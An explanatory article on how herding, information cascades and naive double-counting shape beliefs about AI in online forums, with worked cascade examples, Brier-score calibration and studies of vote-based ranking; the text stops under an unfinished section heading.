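# Online Communities and Herd Belief about AI Capabilities and Risk

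## What do herding, information cascades and calibration mean?

Herd belief is belief that people hold at least partly because others around them hold it. Economists and psychologists have long studied it, and a newer setting for it is the forums and social media feeds where people argue about what the latest artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, how soon the next ones will come, and how dangerous they might be. Readers there usually see a post's vote count and replies before any evidence, and often never reach the evidence. Researchers have measured herding mostly in laboratories and financial markets, and much less in communities that discuss AI, so many claims about those communities rely on studies of investors and experimental subjects.

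### Herding and its causes

Herding means moving towards what others believe or do because they believe or do it, whether or not that is reasonable. A traveller who picks a full restaurant over an empty one because it is full is herding, and may well get a better meal as a result. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) offers a test. An investor herds if she would have bought without knowing what other investors had decided, but holds back when she finds that they held back. She also herds if she buys only because others bought. The test compares what she did with what she would have done alone, and nobody can observe the latter.

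The same test works for beliefs about AI. Suppose a programmer reads the published evidence and concludes that AI will do most programming work in ten years. She then spends a month on a forum where everybody says three years, and her estimate drops to four. She herded if she was only following the forum's number, but not if she changed her mind because the regulars showed her test results she had missed.

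One good reason to copy other people is that they may know something. Economists use the term private signal for evidence that one person has and others cannot see. In their simplest models, each signal is right more often than not, say 60% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that pooling many independent signals would bring a group close to certainty. But people often see only what others did and have to guess at the signals behind it. An information cascade is a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores their own signal and copies those before them. It can start once the earlier choices outweigh any single signal.

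Writers use these words loosely. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that "herding" has several meanings in economics, and they use "cascade" only when a person's choice no longer depends on her own signal. A long run of identical choices does not prove a cascade, since people whose signals agree will also choose alike. *Information Cascades*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, defines the term more broadly, as people updating on one another's beliefs until the community's opinion reinforces itself, which is closer to herding in general.

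Social proof means treating popularity, such as upvotes or follower counts, as a sign that something is true or good. People on websites often learn from others only through these numbers. The strength of this evidence depends on what the voters did before voting. Five hundred upvotes on a post about software are strong evidence about the software if the voters tried it, but not if they only liked the headline.

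People also copy others to fit in or to avoid the consequences of standing out. Bikhchandani and Sharma list a preference for conformity among the causes of herding, along with the incentives of fund managers, who may earn more or keep their jobs more easily if they do what other managers do. A manager who loses money when others do can blame the market. Commentators and researchers with reputations to protect may face similar incentives when they discuss AI, though this is an analogy from finance.

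Sometimes a person gains more from a choice because others have made it too. The standard example is a bank run, in which even a customer who thinks the bank is sound does better by joining the queue once enough others are withdrawing their money. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubted that this effect mattered much for ordinary investing. It plausibly influences which AI tools people adopt, since widely used tools attract more support and add-ons. People who own shares in an AI company also benefit when others come to believe in the technology, but this gives them a motive to persuade others and need not make anyone copy.

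A crowd can also move together without copying if its members all respond to a common shock, which is news that reaches everyone at once. If interest rates jump and thousands of investors sell shares on the same afternoon, each may be reacting to the rate rather than to the others. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and say it may be impossible to distinguish from real herding. The best that researchers can usually do is subtract the effect of public news and see whether people still move together. Even then, the remainder could come from learning, reputation or pay, and trading records do not show why the traders acted.

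It is similarly hard to tell why a forum turns optimistic within an hour of a company releasing a new AI model. Some of the change may be a peer effect, meaning a change in one person's belief or action caused by the beliefs or actions of others in the group. Some of it is a direct response to the release. Posts have time stamps and sometimes give reasons, which is more information than a trading record provides.

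The cause of an agreement affects how long it lasts. People in a cascade are close to indifferent between the two options, so, as Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, a modest piece of public news can be enough to overturn even a long-standing cascade. Pressure to conform, by contrast, tends to hold a practice in place. Herding could therefore be present both in a forum whose consensus reverses overnight and in one whose consensus never changes.

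### Deference and the independent impression

Deference means adopting another person's judgement because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. Everyone does it, and mostly they should. For example, it makes sense for a patient to take a doctor's advice about a minor ailment, because reading the clinical trials would take more time than it is worth.

Deferring to others causes trouble when people don't say they are doing it. Suppose Ann has studied the evidence and expects some AI milestone in 2030. Ben, Carla and Dev have not studied it, trust Ann, and each post "2030". Eve arrives, counts four people who agree, and becomes more confident than Ann, although all four estimates come from Ann.

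Members of a few online communities have tried to fix this by naming two kinds of belief. An independent impression is what a person would conclude from their own evidence before allowing for others' views. It can take in other people's arguments, but not the mere fact that they hold their views. EA Forum's *Independent impression*, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, contrasts it with an "all-things-considered belief", which does allow for others' views. The page traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for it. *Independent impressions* (MichaelA, 2021), a widely read post on the same forum, recommends keeping the two beliefs separate, saying which one you are reporting, and acting on the all-things-considered one. If Ben, Carla and Dev had done this, Eve would have counted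 correctly.

People have raised objections to keeping the two beliefs separate. The economist Robin Hanson asked in 2009 how to treat something a person half remembers looking up years ago, which seems to be neither quite their own evidence nor quite someone else's. Commenters on MichaelA's post doubted that anyone can keep the two beliefs separate for long, because friends' opinions influence what seems obvious. Another commenter argued that people should often act on their independent impressions as well, since a community whose members all act on the same blended view may focus too much on the single most likely scenario. MichaelA partly disagreed, because people differ in their skills and cannot all form informed views on everything. Nobody in the exchange had measured whether keeping the beliefs separate works.

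### Calibration and the Brier score

Whether people copied each other is a separate question from whether they were right. The usual starting point for judging probability forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) applies this check to 743 forecasts that staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had made and scored as true or false. The stated probabilities matched the outcomes reasonably well over most of the range. Events that staff had called at least 90% likely happened only a little more than half the time, but there were just eight such forecasts. Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, and a single outcome provides almost no evidence about it.

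A forecaster can be calibrated and still useless. Prieto imagines a market in which about half of all shares rise in any month. Someone who gives every share a 50% chance of rising will be perfectly calibrated but never make any money. A good forecaster also has to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, so ten forecasts of 80%, eight of which come true, average 0.16. Forecasts of 100% on the same ten questions would have averaged 0.20, and forecasts of 50% would have averaged 0.25.

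In general, honest forecasts get the best expected score. If the real chance of an event is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is unavoidable uncertainty. The second is the penalty for saying anything other than p, and it is zero only when f equals p. Brier (1950) proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written for weather forecasters, because he worried that existing scoring systems tempted them to hedge or play the system instead of reporting what they thought.

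Comparing Brier scores can be misleading because sources use different scales. Brier's own scale runs from 0 to 2, because it adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain". The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that this exactly doubles the score for any yes-or-no question. Prieto notes that a score of 0.21 for untrained participants in a forecasting tournament appears as 0.42 in the original paper.

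The benchmark of 0.25, the Brier score for always saying 50%, can also mislead. Open Philanthropy's average of 0.217 was only somewhat better, on questions that came true about half the time. For rarer events, 0.25 is easier to beat. In Brier's sample it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. Scores are therefore comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, or questions of similar difficulty.

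A group that copies one excellent forecaster can be much better calibrated than a group whose members judge independently. But the members who copy will all be wrong when that forecaster is wrong, so a hundred matching forecasts carry little more information than one.

### Where people discuss AI

Researchers, company executives, investors and commentators post publicly about AI on X, formerly Twitter, often within minutes of an announcement. The site's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers, and X's published code ranks both by how much an AI model predicts the user will engage with them. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X released a version of this code in January 2026. Gregor Wiedemann judged it less transparent than it first appears in Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. Earlier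 code openly showed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, the site's owner, but the new version leaves selection to the model.

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, whose members mostly write under pseudonyms. r/singularity attracts enthusiasts who expect very powerful AI soon, and r/MachineLearning attracts researchers and engineers who discuss papers and tools. People worried about AI have their own subreddits, such as r/AIDangers. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) studied r/AIDangers and one other subreddit, which together had over 26,500 members. Reddit ranks posts by upvotes minus downvotes and favors newer ones. In the version of the formula in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, a post needs ten times the net votes to match one submitted twelve and a half hours later. Reddit shows the highest-scoring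 comments first by default, according to *What Is Reddit?*.

Hacker News belongs to the start-up investor Y Combinator and draws programmers and company founders. Its ranking divides a story's points by a power of the story's age, and the Hacker News FAQ lists further adjustments for user flags, overheated discussions and moderators' decisions. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), the site then severely penalized stories it treated as controversial once they passed 40 comments. Users with high karma, the running total of votes on what they have written, get no boost for their posts.

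LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of advanced AI. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, whose members try to figure out how to do the most good, and many of them work on AI risk. The two sites share software and sort posts by votes and age. On both, a vote from a user with high karma counts for more than a newcomer's.

Investor forums make a useful comparison because share prices publicly record what happened next. r/wallstreetbets is a subreddit for amateur traders who like risky bets, and it ranks posts the way the rest of Reddit does. It became famous for meme stocks, shares whose price depends largely on attention and enthusiasm on social media. StockTwits is a message service for investors that usually shows the newest posts first. Users tag each short post with the share it concerns and can mark it bullish or bearish. These labels give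 researchers explicit, timestamped opinions, which are hard to find in arguments about AI.

### Why AI invites copying

A few companies hold the strongest evidence about AI. They train the most capable systems and test them before release, so their employees know things that outsiders can only guess at. In the terms of herding models, people's private signals are very unequal. It therefore makes sense for outsiders to watch what insiders say and do, and a hint from an employee can spread widely as a result. But employees may also hold shares or sincerely believe in the company's mission, and outsiders cannot easily correct for the influence of either on what employees say and do.

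Public demonstrations help only to a limited extent. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that people can have private signals even when all the data are public, if they differ over how good the data are. Their example is whether a government has doctored its economic figures. A video of an AI agent building a website raises similar doubts, because the company may have shown the best of fifty attempts, or the task may resemble something in the training data. Checking takes hours and some expertise, while reading the top comment takes seconds. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, in general, people have less reason to gather their own information when information from others is freely available.

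There is also a great deal to keep up with, even for professionals. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and identified the pace of new information as one of four main difficulties the interviewees faced in making sense of the field. The interviews are evidence of this pressure, but they don't show how often people respond to it by copying others.

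An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and many look years or decades ahead. A person who adopts a popular timeline in 2026 may also wait a long time for decisive evidence against it. Ordinary forecasting practice offers little help at that range. For example, only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions looked four or more years ahead.

Some questions resolve quickly. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and a forecast that some AI system will pass 90% on a given benchmark by December can be checked in January. Forecasts of human extinction from AI are much harder to score. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasters, and if it did not, their scores would barely differ. Someone who had put the risk at 10% would score 0.01 and someone who had put it at 1% would score 0.0001, though the two would probably want very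 different laws. Forecasters can build a record on benchmark questions in the meantime, but it is uncertain how far skill at those carries over to the extinction question.

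## How can sensible people copy one another into a false belief?

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when every member reasons correctly and wants only to be right. Economists explained how in two independent papers published in 1992. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who arrive one at a time and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private signal about which is better, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A arrives first.

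She goes to A. The second person can tell that she had a signal for A, which cancels out his own signal for B, so he falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. He would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing by watching him and is in the same position he was. All 100 eat at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

The second person chose sensibly for himself, but his choice hid his signal from everyone behind him. If he had followed his signal, the third person would have known of one signal for each restaurant, her own signal would have sent her to B, and the rest would have followed her. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality. It can be so large that people who did not yet know their place in the queue would all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

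### A worked example

Banerjee's story depends on an unlucky first arrival. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such bad luck leads a whole group to the wrong choice. Their model can be restated with programmers who decide, in a fixed order, whether to subscribe to an AI coding tool that has a 50% chance of being worth its price. Each programmer tries the tool for an afternoon, which leaves the right impression 70% of the time. Everyone sees who subscribed earlier but not how anyone else's afternoon went. Each uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, and subscribes if the tool is more likely than not to be worth its price. Anyone left at exactly 50% tosses a coin.

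Suppose the tool is good. Fay goes first and follows her own impression, so she subscribes with a probability of 70%. George can infer her impression from her decision. If his own agrees with it, he does the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses the coin. The chance that both subscribe is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 59.5%, where 0.15 is the chance that George gets a bad impression but subscribes because of the coin toss. The chance that both decline is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases, one subscribes and the other declines.

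Hana decides third. If Fay and George both subscribed, she should think the tool is about 75% likely to be good, because two subscriptions are three times as likely with a good tool as with a bad one. A bad afternoon of her own would lower that only to 57%, so she subscribes whatever her afternoon was like. This is an information cascade. Ian, who comes fourth, learns nothing about Hana's afternoon from her decision, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If Fay and George both declined, everyone else declines by the same reasoning. If one subscribed and the other declined, their impressions must have been opposite, and Hana decides as if she were first.

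| Programmers who have decided | Group settled on the right answer | Not yet settled | Group settled on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 21.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 4.4% | 23.6% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 0.9% | 24.5% |
| Very many | 75.3% | 0% | 24.7% |

When a pair splits, the next pair starts over, so the ratio of right to wrong cascades stays at 59.5 to 19.5, and in the long run about a quarter of groups settle on the wrong answer. For a signal that is right with probability p, the long-run chance of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which rises as the evidence improves. Cascades form quickly even when the evidence is weak. If each person's evidence were barely more informative than a coin toss, fewer than one group in a thousand would still be undecided after ten people.

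A programmer who ignored her colleagues would be right 70% of the time, and watching any number of them would raise that to only about 75%. If 11 programmers instead tried the tool without seeing one another's decisions and then took a majority vote, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. A thousand subscribers in a cascade try the tool far more times in total, but their decisions depend on only the first few trials.

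The figure of one in four depends partly on the assumption that people who are torn flip a coin. In their later survey of the field, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that these people follow their own impression. A cascade then starts only after two impressions that actually agree, and by the survey's formula about 84% of groups reach the right answer. That is considerably better, but still below the accuracy of 11 independent voters.

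A slightly better-informed first mover makes things worse. If everyone knows that Fay's impression is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, George and all the others defer to her even when their own impressions disagree, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. A much better-informed first mover helps, because a group that copies someone who is right 95% of the time is also right 95% of the time. Outsiders who copy the insiders at AI companies therefore gain if the insiders know much more than they do, but if the insiders know only slightly more, the outsiders lose what they could have learned from one another. The problem is old. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

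### Why a cascade breaks easily

The same example shows why even a long cascade is fragile. After two subscriptions, Hana thinks the tool is 75% likely to be good. The thousandth programmer also thinks so, because she knows that everyone from Hana onwards would have subscribed regardless of their own evidence.

Now suppose a magazine publishes an unfavourable review, and that such reviews are right only 60% of the time, which makes them weaker evidence than a single afternoon with the tool. The review lowers the thousandth programmer's estimate to 67%. If her own afternoon also went badly, her estimate falls to 47% and she declines to subscribe. Her decision now depends on her afternoon, so the next person can learn from it. The group may go back to subscribing, since the review does not settle the question, but for a while people's private evidence affects their decisions again.

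Repeated public news makes a group much more likely to settle on the correct belief. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens among 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public information, about 81% of groups are in the correct cascade by the end. An average of one public signal over the whole sequence raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%, even though each public signal is only as reliable as one person's private signal.

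As a possible real case, they cite 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village who were offered a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as their old one. None used it in 1945, 60% did in 1947, and only 3% did in 1949, because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse. The reversal was fast, but the growers had eaten the maize by then and may have learned from experience. The adoption figures also cannot show whether anyone had ignored their own evidence in the first place.

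Early public news can also do harm. If a weak report comes out before anyone has decided, people follow it and stop revealing what they know, just as they do with the slightly better-informed first mover. The 1992 paper gives the example of oat bran, which became popular when early medical reports linked it to lower cholesterol and lost popularity when a new study contradicted them. A later study found it moderately effective.

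### When groups reach the truth anyway

In the programmers' case, an afternoon's evidence is never more than 70% reliable. Smith and Sørensen (2000) removed this kind of limit in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*. Suppose private evidence can be almost arbitrarily strong, and occasionally someone has very strong evidence, for example from a careful trial with hundreds of colleagues. However long the group has been wrong, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to go against it. Those who come after her can infer that her evidence was strong, so they follow her. Such groups eventually settle on the truth, and a wrong herd can last only if there is a limit on how strong private evidence can be.

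The risk of a wrong herd also depends on how strong private evidence can be. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, show that if the strongest possible private evidence makes a person 95% sure, a group that reasons correctly will herd on a false belief no more than about 5% of the time.

However, a group may take a very long time to settle on the right belief. An earlier draft, Smith and Sørensen (1996), showed that when a correct herd is inevitable, the average time before it starts is infinite unless some signals reveal the truth outright. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that no data could distinguish a world where very strong evidence is extremely rare from one where it does not exist. In practice, a group that will eventually be right may look the same as one that is stuck.

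Differences in taste also make it harder to learn from other people's choices. If some programmers care mostly about speed and others about privacy, an observer cannot be sure whether a colleague rejected a tool because it is bad or because it doesn't suit that colleague. Smith and Sørensen found that learning can stop in such a group without any herd forming. People go on choosing differently, and their past choices no longer help anyone decide.

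More informative reports can prevent cascades even if nobody has strong evidence. Suppose each programmer announces a probability that the tool is good, and everyone knows that the others are doing the same calculation. Fay has a good afternoon with it and says 70%. George has one too and says 84%. Hana has a bad one and says 70%. Everyone after her can infer from the drop that her afternoon was bad, even though she never described it. If they had only made a yes-or-no choice, all three would have subscribed, and nobody after Hana could have learned this. When people announce probabilities, later programmers combine all the evidence and approach certainty about the truth.

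This works only if the scale is fine and covers the whole range. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a scale that stops at 75%. Once the evidence has pushed the group well above that point, everybody reports the maximum, which again hides their private signals. People who round to "likely" or "very likely" lose information in a similar way. How choices are rewarded also matters. In Banerjee's full model, people can choose any point on a line, but only the exact right point earns a reward, so nobody gains from adjusting a little towards their own signal and wrong herds still occur.

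The most direct remedy is for people to share the evidence itself. If every programmer could read an honest account of every earlier programmer's afternoon, the group would almost certainly reach the right answer. Sharing only some of the evidence is not enough, and Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often leave out some of their reasons, especially those they got from others. Hearing one colleague's account improves your private signal slightly, as a more informative afternoon of your own would, and this makes wrong cascades less common but doesn't eliminate them.

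If trying the tool takes any time or money, then in the simple model only Fay tries it, because George would do no worse by copying her. The group is then right 70% of the time, however large it is. If asking colleagues for their reasons takes even a little effort, people eventually stop asking, and wrong cascades can form again.

### Counting one source many times

The models so far assume that people know when others are copying. Eyster and Rabin studied naive herders, who treat each person's choice as if it reflected only that person's private evidence. A naive herder who sees 100 people walk into a restaurant one after another infers 100 signals in its favour, while a correct reasoner infers about two.

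The programmers who announce probabilities show how large this error can become. Each afternoon's evidence is right 70% of the time, so a good afternoon multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 7/3 and a bad one multiplies them by 3/7. Suppose Fay and George have good afternoons and the next three people have bad ones. Fay says 70% and George says 84%, as before. Hana doesn't notice that George's figure already includes Fay's evidence, so she counts Fay's afternoon twice. After her own bad afternoon she says 84%, when the correct answer is 70%. Ian makes the same mistake and says 97% instead of 50%. The fifth person says 99.9%, although three of the five afternoons went badly and the correct answer is 30%.

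Under this rule, the fourth person counts the first person's evidence four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times. The first person's evidence carries about half the weight of all the earlier evidence, so even a large amount of later evidence may never outweigh it.

Eyster and Rabin simulated such a group, with private evidence of every strength and probabilities announced on a continuous scale. People who reason correctly always reach the truth under these conditions, but about 11% of the naive groups became certain of the wrong answer. By the tenth person, 11% of naive reasoners gave the truth a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of correct reasoners. These percentages are specific to this set-up, but the underlying result holds for a wide range of signals. Sánchez Peña's *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (2026) repaired a gap in one of the proofs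 without changing its conclusion.

The two kinds of herd differ in how often they become confident in a false claim. If a claim is false, someone who starts at even odds and reasons correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it, whatever other people do. Correct reasoners can often be wrong, but they can only rarely be both wrong and very sure. Strong and widespread confidence in a falsehood therefore needs another explanation, such as naive counting.

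Naive herders can even do worse than if they had ignored everyone's information, including their own, and always said 50%. If the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, as in the Brier score, the simulated groups' average penalty in the long run is about 0.11, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. If the penalty is the fourth power of the error, so that large errors count relatively more, their average penalty is still about 0.11, but always saying 50% would give them only 0.06.

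A naive herd grows more confident with every new member and becomes harder to dislodge, whereas the standard model predicts that a cascade among correct reasoners stays equally fragile however long it lasts. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2016 model by the economist Aislinn Bohren in which some people decide without seeing anyone else's choice and the rest have to guess how many did so. If they greatly underestimate the amount of copying, they may become certain of a falsehood, and if they greatly overestimate it, they never settle on a belief because a few dissenters are always enough to change their minds.

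Eve was a naive herder because she saw three people repeat Ann's forecast of 2030 and counted four independent opinions. She could have corrected her count by dividing by four, but only if she had known where the forecasts came from.

### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the cascade model by paying participants for correctly guessing which of two urns was in use. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn and then guessed aloud, in turn, so later participants knew the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. When the first guesses agreed, it became rational to repeat them regardless of one's own draw, and in most such rounds people did.

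Hung and Plott's *Information Cascades* (2001) repeated the experiment and added versions in which a majority decided for the group or participants earned money for agreeing with others. It also found substantial cascades. Kariv's *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory* (2004) asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices, to tell real cascades from runs of matching signals.

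These experiments show that ordinary people can reason their way into a cascade, but other results suggest that they often resist one. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-study of such experiments found that people often stick with their own signal when they would have earned more by following the others.

Someone who relies on their own impression instead of following others does worse for it, but helps those who come later. If the first ten programmers were so sure of themselves that each acted only on the impression from their own afternoon, the eleventh could combine ten independent impressions with her own. She would be right about 92% of the time, the same as a majority vote. The standard model may therefore exaggerate how quickly real groups stop learning.

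Eyster and Rabin do not find this very reassuring. They argue that experimenters have paid too much attention to how people weigh their own evidence against everyone else's, and too little to how they weigh one predecessor against another. A person can put too much trust in the evidence from her own afternoon and still count the evidence from Fay's dozens of times. The early experiments used short sequences, which leave little room for this repeated counting to build up.

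Evidence from outside laboratory experiments on students varies in quality. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own signals. They also cite a study of transplant queues in which patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. Later patients can see a refusal but usually not the reason for it, so this case is close to the model. It is less clear how closely online discussions resemble the model.

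### Does a forum work like the model?

Members of the forum LessWrong have asked this about their own community for years. The forum's reference page on cascades lists posts going back to 2009, including one that offers a tool to hide the authors and vote counts of comments, so that readers can judge the comments without being influenced by either. In 2019 two members opened a longer discussion, with up to $800 in prizes for useful contributions. One of them paid for half of the prize money through a forecasting project that he hoped would protect people working on AI safety and policy from cascades.

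The two members worried that people share their conclusions without the reasons behind them, as in the example of Ann and Eve. They distinguished this from sloppy research standards and from arguing to please one's own side. They thought cascades would continue even if everyone were honest and careful, and the economists' models support this view.

One commenter doubted that cascades were the main problem, at least in forecasting. Researchers have found that the average of many people's forecasts often becomes more accurate when it is pushed further from 50%. If people were mainly counting the same evidence repeatedly, the average would already be too extreme, and pushing it further would make it worse. This is a good argument about the forecasts in those studies, but it is weaker for a forum, where people commonly read the thread before they form a view.

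The same commenter thought that discussion could stop cascades. A forecaster might write that her own model gives 25%, that the consensus is 90%, and that she weights the two equally to get 57.5%. Readers could then use the 25% as new evidence without counting the consensus twice. On this view, cascades arise mainly where there is little discussion, as when researchers publish papers that rely on one another's conclusions.

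Economic theory supports this up to a point. Upvotes are similar to the programmers' subscriptions because they are yes-or-no choices that carry no reasons, and a reader sees the total before adding a vote. Researchers have directly tested how votes spread a claim. Comments are closer to the conditions in which groups learn, because people can state probabilities, describe what they tried and answer questions. A forum where all communication worked like this would face little risk of cascades in the strict sense.

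Real threads fall short of the programmers' situation in ways that matter more for naive counting than for cascades. The programmers know their order and what each of them has seen. On a forum, nobody knows who has read whom, and a person who writes "about 60%" seldom says how much of that came from other commenters. Readers can infer private evidence from fine-grained probabilities only if they can subtract what was already public. Those who cannot are in the naive herders' position, and the same numbers can make them more certain of a mistake. Repeated discussion does not always help, even with new evidence. Eyster and Rabin analysed three naive people who took turns indefinitely and received fresh evidence every time, and found that they could still become convinced of something false.

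People on a forum may also base their opinions on the same evidence. The calculation that a majority of 11 voters is right 92% of the time assumes that each voter formed an impression independently. If all 11 relied on the same widely shared test of a new AI model, and such tests are right 70% of the time, their vote is also right 70% of the time. Explaining their reasons in full would not make the vote more accurate. This is a common shock, in which one source affects everyone, rather than copying, but a newcomer counting heads would be misled just as badly.

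The 2019 discussion did not establish how often any of this happens. The members who started it wrote that they understood the idea but did not know how to measure the harm, and the sceptical commenter thought that even designing an experiment would be harder than it sounded. Researchers would need members' independent impressions from before they read the thread, which forums do not normally collect.

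## How do votes and rankings let a claim about AI spread before it is checked?

Researchers have measured how much of a post's popularity comes from its earlier popularity by adding votes to forum posts at random and watching what other people do next. None of these experiments involved claims about AI, but a recent study of two AI forums looked at how soon anyone asked for evidence.

### Why early votes last

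On most discussion sites, a vote changes the number beside a post, which later readers may treat as social proof, and the post's position on the page, which affects how many people see it. Ranking formulas give the first few votes much more influence over position than later votes.

mitodl's *Sorting*, developers' notes on software that imitates Reddit's public code, also gives Reddit's rule that a post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one submitted twelve and a half hours later. The rule is logarithmic, so going from 1 point to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100. Going from 1 point to 2 lifts a post as much as submitting it 3 hours and 45 minutes later would. One more vote on a post with 100 points is worth about three minutes.

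*Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives Hacker News's formula, before penalties, as (points − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8. Age has the larger exponent, so every story sinks eventually. A story with 100 points after one hour would need about 2,240 points after ten hours to keep the same value. Hacker News may have changed these numbers since then. Ruby's *LessWrong FAQ* (2019), written by a member of that forum's staff, says LessWrong ranks its latest posts by the same formula.

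A careful check can come too late to reach most of the people who saw a claim. Suppose somebody posts that a new AI model can do a week's accounting in an hour. By the time a reader has spent the evening testing the claim, most of the post's audience has already seen it. She can comment on a thread that is falling in the rankings, or start a new post, which begins with no votes and may reach different people.

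Comments have a similar problem. One user complained in a reply to the LessWrong page that early comments keep gaining votes because they are at the top, where most people stop reading, while good late comments go unnoticed. Reddit makes this worse in long threads by showing only the top 200 comments by default.

People can upvote a post without believing it. LessWrong asks its members to upvote things they want to see more of, and in 2022 it began letting them vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, while most sites use a single vote for both.

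Comments can also move a post up the rankings. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts, every two minutes for 11 months in 2022 and 2023. They compared posts that were similar except for how many comments they had just received. More than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11% and lowered its odds of moving down by about 12%. Climbing at least one place then brought in about 8% more comments over the next two minutes. Because this was not an experiment, the posts may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

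Comments that dispute a claim may also help it spread. Chan and colleagues did not separate objections from praise, but they found that a larger share of toxic or deleted comments made almost no difference to a post's movement. If Reddit's ranking also counts objections the same as praise, then fifty people who comment "where is the evidence?" will push the claim up the page and bring it more readers, though those readers can see the objections if they open the thread.

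### The same songs in eight worlds

A post may be popular because it is good or because it got lucky early. To tell which, researchers would have to start the same set of posts from zero several times and see whether the same ones became popular. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

One experiment recruited 14,341 visitors, mostly American teenagers and young adults, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free. A randomly chosen fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started at zero downloads in every world. The researchers used the choices of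 the visitors who saw no download counts to measure how appealing each song was on its own.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In the first, the website showed download counts beside songs arranged in random order. In the second, it listed the songs in order of downloads, much as a forum's front page lists posts.

In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. The rankings also differed from world to world. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", a song that ranked 26th out of 48 among the independent listeners, but first in one world and 40th in another.

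Both effects were stronger when the website sorted songs by popularity. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because the two experiments ran one after the other and had different visitors. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second. The researchers did not think the difference between the groups mattered much. It also makes sense that sorting would have an effect, because the median visitor listened to only one song, which gave the songs that people noticed first a large advantage.

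False popularity can become real in the same way. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking partway through a similar experiment, so new visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false rank. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but the false ranking weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

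The music experiments are a good guide to which claims about AI become prominent before anyone has checked them, but a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Unlike a song, a claim that an AI model passes a medical exam can be false, and somebody may eventually run the exam. Salganik and colleagues point out that the experiments also understate how much people influence one another, because visitors could not discuss the songs and saw no advertising or reviews.

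### What one planted vote does

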